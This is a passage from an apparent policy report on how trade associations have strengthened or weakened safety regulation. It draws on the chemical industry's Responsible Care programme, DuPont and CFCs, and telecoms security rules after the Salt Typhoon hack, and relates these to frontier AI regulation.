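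### Do consensus procedures favour the weakest requirement?

Consensus gives reluctant companies ways to weaken a standard. They can hold out for a recommendation instead of a requirement, as the anonymous expert on both committees said technology companies often did at ISO and IEC. They can also prolong the argument. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that industry involvement in standard-setting could weaken the limits on AI systems that act with little human supervision.

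Unlike an association's letter, a standard under the AI Act has to meet a minimum. In the earlier example, five members must all consent, and they settle on a strictness of 30 because four want 30 and one wants 80. If the Commission refused to recognise any standard below 50, a text at 30 would bring no legal presumption. The four would have to choose between accepting 50 and having no recognised standard, and they may well accept 50 if the presumption saves them enough legal trouble. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 fits this pattern, because the companies' preferred text did not match the Act. Delay remains attractive, however, if companies expect the EU to postpone their duties until the standards are ready.

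The procedure can also spread leading companies' practices. Kris Shrishak, who took part in standard-setting for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so companies with an existing internal policy can set the starting point. Other companies have to catch up if that policy is demanding, but a weak policy gains credibility from being in the standard, and the company that wrote it has little to change.

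The first draft may therefore matter more than the voting rule. British officials wrote the first draft of their code and controlled the text until they had responded to the consultation. ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, has the same number of principles as the British code, but individual provisions may have been weakened. The standard is free, so anyone can check by comparing each "shall" and "should" in the two texts.

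The legal scholars Yeung and Shaw worry that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit their commercial interests (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*). They want the Commission to take charge of standards that provoke serious political disagreement and issue them as "common specifications". Companies would then have to make their case to officials who answer for the text. The Commission would still need technical advice from people who build these systems, many of whom work for the companies it regulates.

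## What did chemical industry associations do to safety rules?

Chemical industry associations have helped make some safety rules stricter and others weaker. In the early years of the American industry's own safety programme, companies in the programme had fewer accidents than similar companies outside it, but they polluted more. In 1986 an association of companies that made or used ozone-depleting chemicals accepted international limits after its most powerful member changed its position. When legislators wrote general chemicals laws, associations accepted new duties but pressed for exemptions or limits on state laws. Researchers know more about these cases than about AI because they can examine what happened at the plants as well as what the rules required.

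### What Responsible Care required

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, as King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Polls showed that people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a company that ran its plants well could still suffer for a competitor's accident.

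The industry responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes. The programme began in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. In October 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council (ACC), made it a condition of membership. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and governments distrust.

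The six American codes contained more than 100 management practices. They set out which procedures a company should have, but not what results it should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for ongoing reductions in waste but set no target for their size. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox wrote. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also limited the penalties the association could impose. One board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It relied on advice and on embarrassing the executives of lagging companies, who had to face their peers at meetings.

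This pressure might have been enough to make the laggards improve. But a company might also have been a free rider, joining for the good reputation and changing nothing. If outsiders could not tell which members had made changes, the programme would let the worst polluters pass for average ones.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested this with the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register of the emissions that American plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, using the size of accidental spill that requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected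 for its size and line of business.

Members of Responsible Care were larger and better known than non-members, and polluted more than was typical for their line of business. They also reduced their relative emissions more slowly. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, but that method had little data to draw on because few companies joined or left the program. Neither method showed members improving faster than non-members.

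The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Anyone studying only members could therefore have credited Responsible Care with improvements that companies outside the programme were also making.

Dirtier companies were more likely to join, so simply comparing members with non-members may confuse the programme's effect with the kind of company it attracted. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. That pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so a change there is more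 likely to come from membership. The reasoning fails if Dow uses what it learns in New Jersey to cut pollution in Louisiana.

In the published study, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average relative to equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across the whole sample fell by 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel about three and a half years of that decline.

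Membership may have reduced the outside pressure on companies to improve. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. A plant's current performance does not trigger planned inspections, so members did not receive fewer simply because they had fewer problems at the time. The finding concerns workplace safety, not pollution, and members were no less likely to be inspected overall. Still, it suggests that an association can weaken the enforcement of public rules without seeking changes to them.

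### Why accidents were different

Responsible Care did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 percent, between 1988 and 2001. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

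A plausible reason for the contrast is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A company that already wants to prevent explosions can use an association's advice on how to do it. Advice is less useful when a company knows how to cut its emissions but does not want to pay for it.

The benefit may not have lasted. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found no significant reduction in members' accidents between 1995 and 2010. It suggests that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. If other companies learned from members, comparing the two groups would understate the programme's effect.

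### Did outside certification help?

Critics of Responsible Care had long complained that nobody checked the members. In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, called 192 members' facilities with nine questions about policies they had promised to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those, or about one in ten of all the facilities called, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey two years later, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

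The ACC approved mandatory certification by independent auditors in June 2002. That October, Yosie defended the programme against King and Lenox's findings. He told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Certification became compulsory in 2005, and members had to renew it every three years.

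*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), compared 821 plants inside and outside Responsible Care from 1996 to 2010 and found that third-party certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. These results do not rule out a small benefit, but they count against the hope that an outside auditor would be enough to repair the programme.

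The auditors checked management practices, which may explain the result. A company could pass with a well-documented system for reducing pollution and still reduce it very little. AI audits that check only whether a developer followed its own safety plan have the same weakness.

The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations went further, assessing members' plants and twice passing its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In one case the commission did its own inspection and ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research crediting the institute with a large reduction in accident risk. They note that it had fewer members than the chemical association and that regulation limited competition between them, so the threat from the regulator was not the only difference between the two industries.

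### Who moved first on ozone-depleting chemicals?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont was the largest producer, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend its limits from aerosols to other uses, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an association of producers and users, to resist the plan (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

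British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, also believed that the United States would impose strict rules unless the industry acted. DuPont's senior managers accepted that production should stop growing, and its officials worked through the Alliance to persuade CFC users to accept this too.

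The Alliance announced its new position first, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont waited for this before revealing its own change of policy in September 1986. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, credits DuPont alone with breaking the industry's united opposition to international limits. Both accounts can be true if DuPont led in private and let the Alliance speak first. Neither DuPont nor the Alliance led the wider debate, since environmental groups had demanded immediate cuts in the spring of that year.

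In a statement sent with a letter of 26 September, DuPont called for an international agreement to limit worldwide emissions, but said that current levels posed no immediate danger. It wanted to restrain growth rather than reduce production. The table covers the Alliance and DuPont from that point on.

| Date | Alliance | DuPont |
|---|---|---|
| September 1987, signing of the Montreal Protocol | Said that a freeze alone would cost the United States $1 billion | Supported the treaty, but said that mandatory cuts were unnecessary |
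| December 1987 | Praised the EPA's proposal to carry out the treaty's 50 percent cut | Had preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years |
| March 1988 | Its user members worried about supplies for existing equipment | Announced by itself that it would stop making CFCs |
| 1989 | Warned against rapid limits on the main substitutes | Was expanding production of those substitutes |

The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reports the positions at the signing, and the same newspaper's *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reports the Alliance's praise for the EPA.

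The Alliance was useful to DuPont in 1986 because the users had billions of dollars of equipment that depended on CFCs. If they had fought the treaty, governments would have found it harder to agree. But DuPont did not wait for them when it took the stricter step of a complete phase-out, which it decided on within a week of a scientific report that found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. One of its vice-presidents argued that another producer would otherwise withdraw first and get the credit.

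### What did DuPont stand to gain?

DuPont's officials said they followed the science. One told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects of the phase-out decision during the week it was made. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that managers didn't need to, because they had understood the commercial case since 1986.

CFCs had become a poor business. After the American restrictions on aerosols, producers had too much capacity, and prices barely rose in real terms for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, though a DuPont spokeswoman gave the Los Angeles Times a figure of two to five. Making substitutes also required complicated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, which would keep smaller competitors out.

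DuPont had a head start in developing substitutes for CFCs. It spent about $70 million on the research in the late 1970s, Falkner reports, and in 1980 it patented a process for making HFC-134a, which became the leading alternative. The head of its CFC division spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market out there", according to Dialogue Earth. But customers would not pay more for substitutes while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs before it could sell the substitutes.

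Manufacturers that used CFCs could absorb the higher price of substitutes because CFCs accounted for only a small part of the price of their products. For example, if a hypothetical $600 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs and the substitute costs ten times as much, the refrigerator becomes $18, or 3 percent, more expensive.

An international limit would also bind DuPont's European competitors. Producers in the United States had lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the earlier American action on aerosols, and DuPont would support the treaty only if assured that it would give the Europeans no advantage.

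The plan only partly worked. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, and Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs. Legislators also restricted HCFCs, substitutes that damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do. DuPont had hoped to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with them.

The Alliance defended HCFCs after it accepted limits on CFCs. Miro and Cox name its chairman as a key figure in negotiations that let companies keep producing HCFCs until 2030. Collective lobbying thus helped strengthen the rules on CFCs, which members were abandoning, and delay rules on the HCFCs they were about to sell.

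### How did associations change chemicals laws?

DuPont had already broken with the Chemical Manufacturers Association in 1980, when it endorsed a version of the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites. DuPont's chairman in those years, Irving Shapiro, thought fighting every environmental bill was counterproductive. In 1976 he had told a senior executive to work with Congress and the EPA on the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals.

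The EU replaced much of its chemicals law with the REACH regulation in 2006. Before then, officials had to find the dangers of most older chemicals themselves. Companies that make or import at least a tonne of a chemical a year must now register it and supply safety data. Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, campaigned against the plan's cost and scope. It wanted officials to set priorities by risk instead of quantity, and it opposed forcing companies to replace hazardous chemicals whose risks they could control.

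The European Commission weakened its draft between a public consultation in May 2003 and its formal proposal that October. It exempted polymers, the main ingredient of plastics, from registration, and it dropped the requirement for full safety reports on chemicals a company makes in quantities below ten tonnes a year. Legislators later reduced the data required for many of these low-volume chemicals.

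The duties to register and to get permission for the most hazardous uses survived. The rule on replacement was a compromise. Applicants must examine alternatives, but for many substances they can still get permission by showing that they adequately control the risk. Cefic, large companies, national associations and the leaders of Britain, France and Germany all wanted changes of this kind, so the outcome doesn't show how much influence Cefic itself had.

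In the United States, the ACC supported a reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act that Congress passed in 2016. The old law had required the EPA to choose the least burdensome restriction that would deal with a risk, and in 1991 a court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos partly because the EPA had not done so. The reform removed that requirement. It also set deadlines for evaluating chemicals already on the market and required the EPA to decide whether each new chemical was safe before companies could sell it.

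In return, the industry got more federal preemption of state rules. States had been restricting chemicals, and the ACC wanted a single national system. Under the reform, states generally cannot adopt new restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the EPA evaluates it, which can take about three years. If the EPA then finds that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk, states cannot restrict the uses it examined. States keep the restrictions they adopted before 22 April 2016, and they can apply for exemptions.

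The reform made federal regulation stronger than it was under the 1976 law. But when a state was ready to act on a dangerous chemical, the reform could leave its residents unprotected by either the state or federal government for years. Legislators face much the same bargain over AI, although the revised FRONTIER Act would let states keep stricter rules.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

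Frontier developers are closer in number to the CFC producers than to the members of Responsible Care. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated the CFC business, and the Frontier Model Forum has six members, while about 160 companies were taking part in Responsible Care by 1996. Small groups can overcome free riding more easily, as Olson argued, and their members can cooperate on safety while competing for customers. After the Montreal Protocol, 13 CFC producers pooled their tests of whether substitutes were toxic or harmed the environment, much as the Forum's members now share information about threats. The broad technology associations have far more members and cover many other subjects, so they lack this advantage.

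Harm from AI is much harder to measure than chemical pollution. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because plants had to report their emissions of each chemical, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent register of the risk each model adds. Incident reports help, but serious incidents are rare. If one developer has a 2 percent chance of a serious incident each year and another has a 4 percent chance, there is a 74 percent chance that neither will have one in five years. Their records would then look the same, even though the second developer is twice as likely to have a serious incident in any year. Members of an AI safety programme could therefore fall behind non-members, as the chemical companies did, without anyone being able to show it.

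AI developers also lack a clear counterpart to DuPont's substitutes. A refrigerator can run on a different coolant, but the same ability may make a model both useful and dangerous, as with finding security flaws. The Montreal Protocol made slower progress where substitutes were less attractive. Governments delayed the phase-out of methyl bromide, a pesticide that strawberry and tomato growers relied on. A developer whose models already pass demanding tests could still gain from a law that keeps models that fail off the market. It would have more reason to support that law than its trade association would if the other members expected to fail.

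A serious AI accident could lead developers to work together, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical company's accident did more harm to other companies after a major crisis in the industry, and that this harm decreased once the industry set up its own regulatory body. Responsible Care thus seems to have protected its members' reputations even though it did not reduce their pollution. AI developers are better known to the public than chemical companies are, so customers may blame one developer and move to another. Legislators are less likely to make that distinction, since a new law would normally cover every large developer.

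Fear of such a law can make a common programme more effective. According to Andrew King in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, successful programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. That threat weakens if officials treat membership as proof of safety. The European Commission already promises less paperwork to companies that sign its AI code. The chemical inspections suggest that it should check whether signatories are safer before relaxing any other requirements.

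## What did telecoms associations do to security rules?

In 2025 three American telecoms associations asked the FCC to withdraw a ruling that carriers must secure their networks, and the FCC did. One of the three, USTelecom, also runs the group that traces illegal robocalls, and phone companies must now by law cooperate with that group. In Britain, associations and operators accepted binding security duties and bargained over deadlines and details. Telecoms associations seem to have been more willing to support a duty when much of its burden fell on companies outside their membership.

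### The FCC's ruling after Salt Typhoon

In September 2024, news broke that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had got into at least eight American communications companies. The hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, as the FCC acknowledged in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025).

The FCC responded on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. It relied on a 1994 wiretapping law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires carriers to ensure that nobody intercepts calls within their "switching premises" without lawful authority. The FCC reasoned that carriers therefore had a duty to keep hackers out. It thought a carrier was unlikely to do so without basic precautions, such as changing default passwords, using multifactor authentication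 and limiting each employee's access. A carrier that left known flaws unpatched would also appear to breach this duty.

The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed rules that would make a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters and satellite providers, write and carry out security plans.

The FCC's commissioners split 3–2 on the Salt Typhoon ruling, according to Communications Daily's *Texas Groups Ask 5th Circuit to Overrule FCC's Salt Typhoon Ruling* (2025), and Brendan Carr, who opposed it, soon became chairman. In February, the trade associations for wireless carriers (CTIA), cable companies (NCTA) and broadband providers (USTelecom) asked the FCC to rescind the ruling. In July, they told officials that it imposed "onerous and vague cybersecurity requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Groups Ask FCC to Rescind Certain Cybersecurity Regulations*.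 Two Texas associations asked a federal appeals court to overturn the ruling.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, was the only organisation to file an opposition to the petition, according to Communications Daily's *Major Trade Associations Urge FCC to Overturn Salt Typhoon Ruling* (2025). EPIC (2025) described the requirements as basic safeguards and pointed out that the breach was still going on.

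On 20 November the FCC voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposed rules. Its new majority argued that the FCC could enforce CALEA only through rules, which it would normally adopt after public comment, and that the January ruling had ignored the limit to switching premises. The earlier majority had already answered the objection about premises by arguing that a carrier has to protect its whole business, because hackers can reach a well-protected switch through office computers, customer websites or suppliers. That is right about how intrusions work, but it doesn't show that Congress gave the FCC power over the whole business.

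The lack of public comment also can't explain why the FCC withdrew the proposed rules, since the FCC would have had to take comments before finishing them. The objection about switching premises would have narrowed any rules based on CALEA, but the proposal also relied on other laws.

The new majority also called the ruling ineffective, saying it did not address the nature of the threats. This is hard to reconcile with the FCC's own description of the hack, because if the hackers exploited known flaws, a duty to patch such flaws addresses the threat fairly directly.

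### What the associations offered instead

In a letter of 16 October, the three associations listed what carriers had done since the hack. Carriers had patched equipment faster, reviewed who had access to it, searched for intruders, closed unnecessary outbound connections and tightened contracts with suppliers. They also committed to sharing more information with the government and one another.

Some of these steps go further than the precautions in the January ruling. But carriers took them only "where practical and commensurate with the risk", and the FCC's summary of the letter contains no deadlines or penalties and does not identify which carrier did what. The exchange therefore diluted the rules by making a legal duty optional. It could still have improved security if carriers did more voluntarily than they would have under the ruling, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

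The FCC named the commitments as a reason for its decision, which is unusually direct evidence that an association's offer mattered. But Carr had opposed the ruling from the start, so the new majority might have rescinded it without any offer. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing that the hack had shown how few incentives companies have to fix such vulnerabilities (Gomez, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025). The associations instead called the requirements "prescriptive and counterproductive" and said that companies needed agility (USTelecom, *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA*, 2025).

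Individual carriers barely appear in the record of this dispute. The FCC lists filings on the petition from the three associations, the Texas Association of Business and EPIC, but none from a carrier. It also reports that AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile say their practices match a voluntary federal security framework, but it cites a 2022 CTIA filing for this.

AT&T and Verizon reassured customers about the hack in their own names, while their associations asked the government to remove the security duty. In December 2024 both companies said their networks were now secure. Senator Maria Cantwell was not satisfied and demanded answers from them in June 2025, according to a document in the FCC's files.

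Toenshoff's theory predicts this for companies that sell to the public. But the dispute was about the meaning of a 1994 law, so the carriers may simply have been sharing the cost of a legal argument.

### How Britain's security code changed

In Britain, Parliament had decided that operators would have security duties before the detailed bargaining began. Mobile UK's *Statement* (2020) supported the framework of the Telecommunications (Security) Bill on behalf of the country's four mobile operators. In January 2021 executives from the operators gave evidence to a committee of MPs (TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses*), separately from Mobile UK and techUK (TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses* (2021)). In Parallel Parliament's *Telecommunications (Security) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021), one MP noted that an operator's written evidence fully supported the bill's objectives.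 These sources show no disagreement between the operators and their association about the principle of the bill.

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 let the government make regulations and issue a code of practice with detailed technical measures. A provider that breaks the regulations can be fined up to 10 percent of its turnover, according to the UK government's *Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations and Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2022). The code is not binding, but the regulator Ofcom and the courts must take it into account.

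The government consulted on drafts of both documents from March to May 2022. The table shows some of the results, as the law firm Clifford Chance, the news site The Stack and techUK described them.

| Subject | Draft of March 2022 | After the consultation |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline for the largest providers | March 2023 | March 2024 |
| Security patches | Install within 14 days or record why not | 14 days for certain critical flaws, otherwise according to risk |
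| Running networks without overseas staff, equipment or data | Required where necessary | Only "appropriate and proportionate" measures |
| Customers' equipment that is out of support | Replace it at the provider's expense | Duty to replace removed |
| Messages that networks exchange to set up calls | Reconstruct them before passing them on | Protect against attacks by other means |
| Records of access to critical functions | Keep for at least 13 months | No change |
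| Special workstations for administrators | Required | No change in principle |
| Functions run by cloud suppliers | Provider must hold the supplier to account | No change |

Accounts differ on the later deadlines. Clifford Chance's *Amended Telecoms Security Requirements* (2022) reports that the largest providers got up to two more years, while The Stack (2022) reports that only the first deadline moved. Either way, providers got more time for the measures due first, which one respondent had calculated made up about 40 percent of the total.

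Some objections were practical. The government dropped the duty to reconstruct messages because a respondent pointed out that the technology did not exist. Other objections were about money, such as the cost of replacing customers' equipment. The government refused to exempt joint ventures that supply their parent companies, and it rejected the argument that the rules on cloud suppliers would put operators at a competitive disadvantage.

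Weakening the text of a rule does not always weaken security, as the patching rule shows. Comms Council UK's *New Telecoms Security Regulations and Code of Practice consultation* (2022) argued that 14 days was too short for most patches, because a careful operator tests each one and warns customers before installing it. Operators would have to record an exception for almost every patch, and the deadline would then protect nobody. But the association, whose members provide internet phone services, also thought 14 days was too long for the most dangerous flaws, and it asked the government to set deadlines by severity.

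The same association wanted a provider's duty to keep its network running without overseas help to depend on the provider's size. As drafted, the duty would have covered a company with annual revenue of £635,000. If households pay an average of £37 a month, such a company serves about 1,430 of them, too few to matter much in a national emergency. The associations opposing California's SB 53 argued the opposite, asking legislators to ignore the size of AI developers. Size is a better guide to risk in telecoms, because a small phone company can't cut off the whole country, whereas a small AI developer could build a dangerous model.

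techUK's *Final details of UK's new telecoms security framework confirmed* (2022) told members that the government had listened to their views, and presented the risk-based patching rule as something techUK had called for. Comms Council UK had asked for much the same thing, and operators may have too. The UK government's *Proposal for new telecoms security regulations and code of practice* counts 38 responses from operators, suppliers and trade bodies but summarises their views together, so it doesn't show whether the associations asked for weaker duties than the operators did.

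### A consultation that could only loosen the draft

The UK government revised the code after Salt Typhoon and published its decisions in June 2026. *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026) names the 30 organisations that responded, including BT, Sky, VodafoneThree, techUK and several smaller associations. But it attributes their opinions to "respondents" or "providers", so the list does little to show which organisation wanted what.

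The government had proposed that operators restart equipment at least once a month to clear malware that does not survive a restart. Most respondents objected that frequent restarts would interrupt service, and the government changed this to periodic restarts where feasible. It dropped a measure calling for systems to detect intrusions in outgoing network messages, which operators considered expensive. It kept a new measure on disabling unused connections but gave operators until December 2029 to comply.

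Some respondents wanted a stricter code, with more measures on automated tools and on the interfaces through which software systems exchange data. One wanted a larger role for internal auditors. The government rejected these requests, partly because it thought it wrong to add burdens after the consultation had closed.

Leaving stricter measures for the next revision is fair to operators, who had no chance to comment on them, but it makes the process lopsided because requests for weaker measures can be accepted straight away. Even if industry were evenly divided, the final text would end up weaker than the draft. Officials who know this can start with a stricter draft than they expect to keep, and comparing the draft with the final text then exaggerates what lobbying achieved. The revised code is stricter than the 2022 code in several places, including a new measure on automated scanning for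 vulnerabilities.

British and American associations made similar complaints about rigid rules, with very different results. The British associations were bargaining over duties that an Act of Parliament already required. The American duty was based on a new reading of an old law, adopted by a majority that was about to lose power, so the associations there could realistically hope to remove it altogether.

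### How caller-ID checks became law

Robocallers often fake the number that appears on the screen, for example to pass as a bank. To expose this, engineers working through internet and telecoms standards bodies developed a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The phone company where a call starts attaches a digital signature that shows how much the company knows about the caller. At the highest level, the company confirms that it knows the caller and that the caller may use the number. At the lowest, it confirms only where the call entered its network. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can warn the person being called or help block the call.

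A phone company gains little from adopting the system alone. Signing calls costs the caller's phone company money, but most of the benefit goes to the people who receive the calls, often on other networks. The FCC's chairman pressed large companies to adopt the system voluntarily by the end of 2019, and AT&T and Comcast exchanged signed calls that year. Companies that earned money from carrying robocalls had no reason to do the same.

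In December 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which ordered the FCC to require caller-ID authentication on networks that use internet technology. The FCC set a deadline of June 2021 for large companies and gave many small ones more time. Engineers had already done the technical work, but they could not impose a deadline or penalise a company that refused.

USTelecom's Industry Traceback Group traces illegal robocalls. A call may pass through several companies, and each knows only which company handed it the call. The group asks the company that delivered the call where it came from, then asks the next company, and so on until it reaches the source. One refusal can end the search. If six companies must answer and each has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the search succeeds only about 53 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, it succeeds about 94 percent of the time.

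Answering tracing requests was voluntary at first, and some companies ignored them. The TRACED Act required the FCC to register a single private group to lead the tracing. The FCC chose USTelecom's group in 2020 and later required phone companies to answer the group's requests. The FCC also required companies to refuse calls sent directly by domestic providers that had not registered in the agency's robocall database. A provider that ignored the rules could now lose the ability to reach other providers' customers. This was a much harsher penalty than expulsion from Responsible Care, which never happened.

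In this case an association did strengthen the rules, since its voluntary project became a duty for companies that had never joined it. The change also suited USTelecom's members, because robocalls annoyed their customers and made people stop answering the phone, and many of the companies that let the calls in were small outsiders. The Salt Typhoon ruling, by contrast, would have exposed the members themselves to enforcement. The new duties have not ended robocalls, partly because signatures can get lost when a call passes through older equipment.

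### Membership and influence in 3GPP

3GPP, a partnership of seven standards bodies from Europe, North America and Asia, sets the standards for mobile networks, including their security features. A company takes part by joining one of these bodies, such as Europe's ETSI. Members try to reach consensus. If they vote, each member has one vote, and a proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast to pass. Trade associations can advise 3GPP on what the market needs, but only the member companies and organisations can vote.

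A multinational can get several votes in 3GPP by entering subsidiaries as separate members, including through different regional bodies, so the rule of one vote per member protects small firms less than it seems to. Multinationals can also afford to send more engineers and write more proposals, which probably matters more because members settle most questions without voting. Large firms may have as much influence in 3GPP as in the committee writing Europe's AI standards, but 3GPP, unlike that committee, publishes the proposals with the companies' names on them, so outsiders can see how large firms use their influence.

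Under CALEA, an American law, a carrier meets its duty to make lawful wiretaps possible if it follows a standard from an industry association or standards body. But the government, or anyone else who considers the standard deficient, can ask the FCC to set a better one. An AI law that relied on industry's testing standards could include the same right.

### Would AI developers want their rivals to be secure?

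Phone companies have to accept traffic from one another, so each has a reason to want the others secured. Frontier AI developers are less closely connected. Criminals who get around the safeguards on one company's model do not gain access to a competitor's, although the same trick may work on both. A rival's accident could still damage the whole industry's reputation, as Bhopal did to the chemical industry's, but that link is weaker and less certain than a shared network.

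Even in telecoms, interconnection has not made companies check on one another reliably. Ofcom supervises 38 large and medium providers and has assessed the first 67 of the code's 258 measures (Ofcom). The UK government's *Ofcom security report for the period October 2024 to October 2025* says Ofcom found good progress overall. But Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that just under half of the largest providers may not be properly applying the supply-chain measures when their supplier is another regulated telecoms company. They may assume that the regulator is already watching the supplier. American carriers' associations also opposed the January ruling, even though it would have bound every connected carrier.

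AI agents that deal with other companies' agents are the closest parallel in AI to the phone network. A business whose agent negotiates or shares data with a stranger's agent will want to know who is responsible for that agent. Developers could jointly write a standard for identifying agents, and each would gain as more of the others adopted it. Developers whose customers preferred to stay anonymous would gain from staying out, so a law might have to require businesses to refuse unidentified agents, as phone companies must refuse calls from unregistered providers. Such refusals could not enforce tests for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that skips the tests can release a model without its competitors' permission.

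## Can outsiders see whom an association speaks for, and can members change it?

Outsiders can often find out who belongs to a trade association and roughly how much it spends on lobbying. Disclosure rules do not require the association to reveal what it asked for, what each member paid or how members voted. A member that disagrees can argue inside the association, dissent in public or leave. When Anthropic left ITI in September 2026, the public learned that ITI's members had disagreed, but ITI kept its position.

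### What American lobbying reports contain

Companies and associations with their own lobbyists report to Congress on the same quarterly form. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), they must list the subject areas and specific issues they lobbied on, the parts of government they contacted and the lobbyists involved. They must also estimate their total lobbying expenses to the nearest $10,000.

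Lobbyists who care about one clause of a bill should identify that clause as well as the bill number, because a long bill can contain many unrelated provisions. But the form does not require them to say whether they support or oppose it. If Anthropic and an association both lobbied on the audits in the FRONTIER Act, each could write "independent audits of frontier developers", and a reader would not know whether they agreed.

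The expense figure covers all subjects together, so an association that spent $1 million on taxes and $50,000 on AI would report the same total as one that did the reverse.

Companies and associations may also calculate their totals differently, because they can choose between two definitions of lobbying. The lobbying law's own definition excludes most lobbying of state officials and the cost of advertisements urging the public to contact legislators. The tax-law definition includes both but covers fewer officials in the executive branch. One association's federal total could therefore include a campaign against California's SB 53 while another's leaves it out.

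The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, checked a random sample of 101 reports from mid-2024 to mid-2025 for compliance with the rules. But a report can comply fully without revealing a position.

### Who is behind the association?

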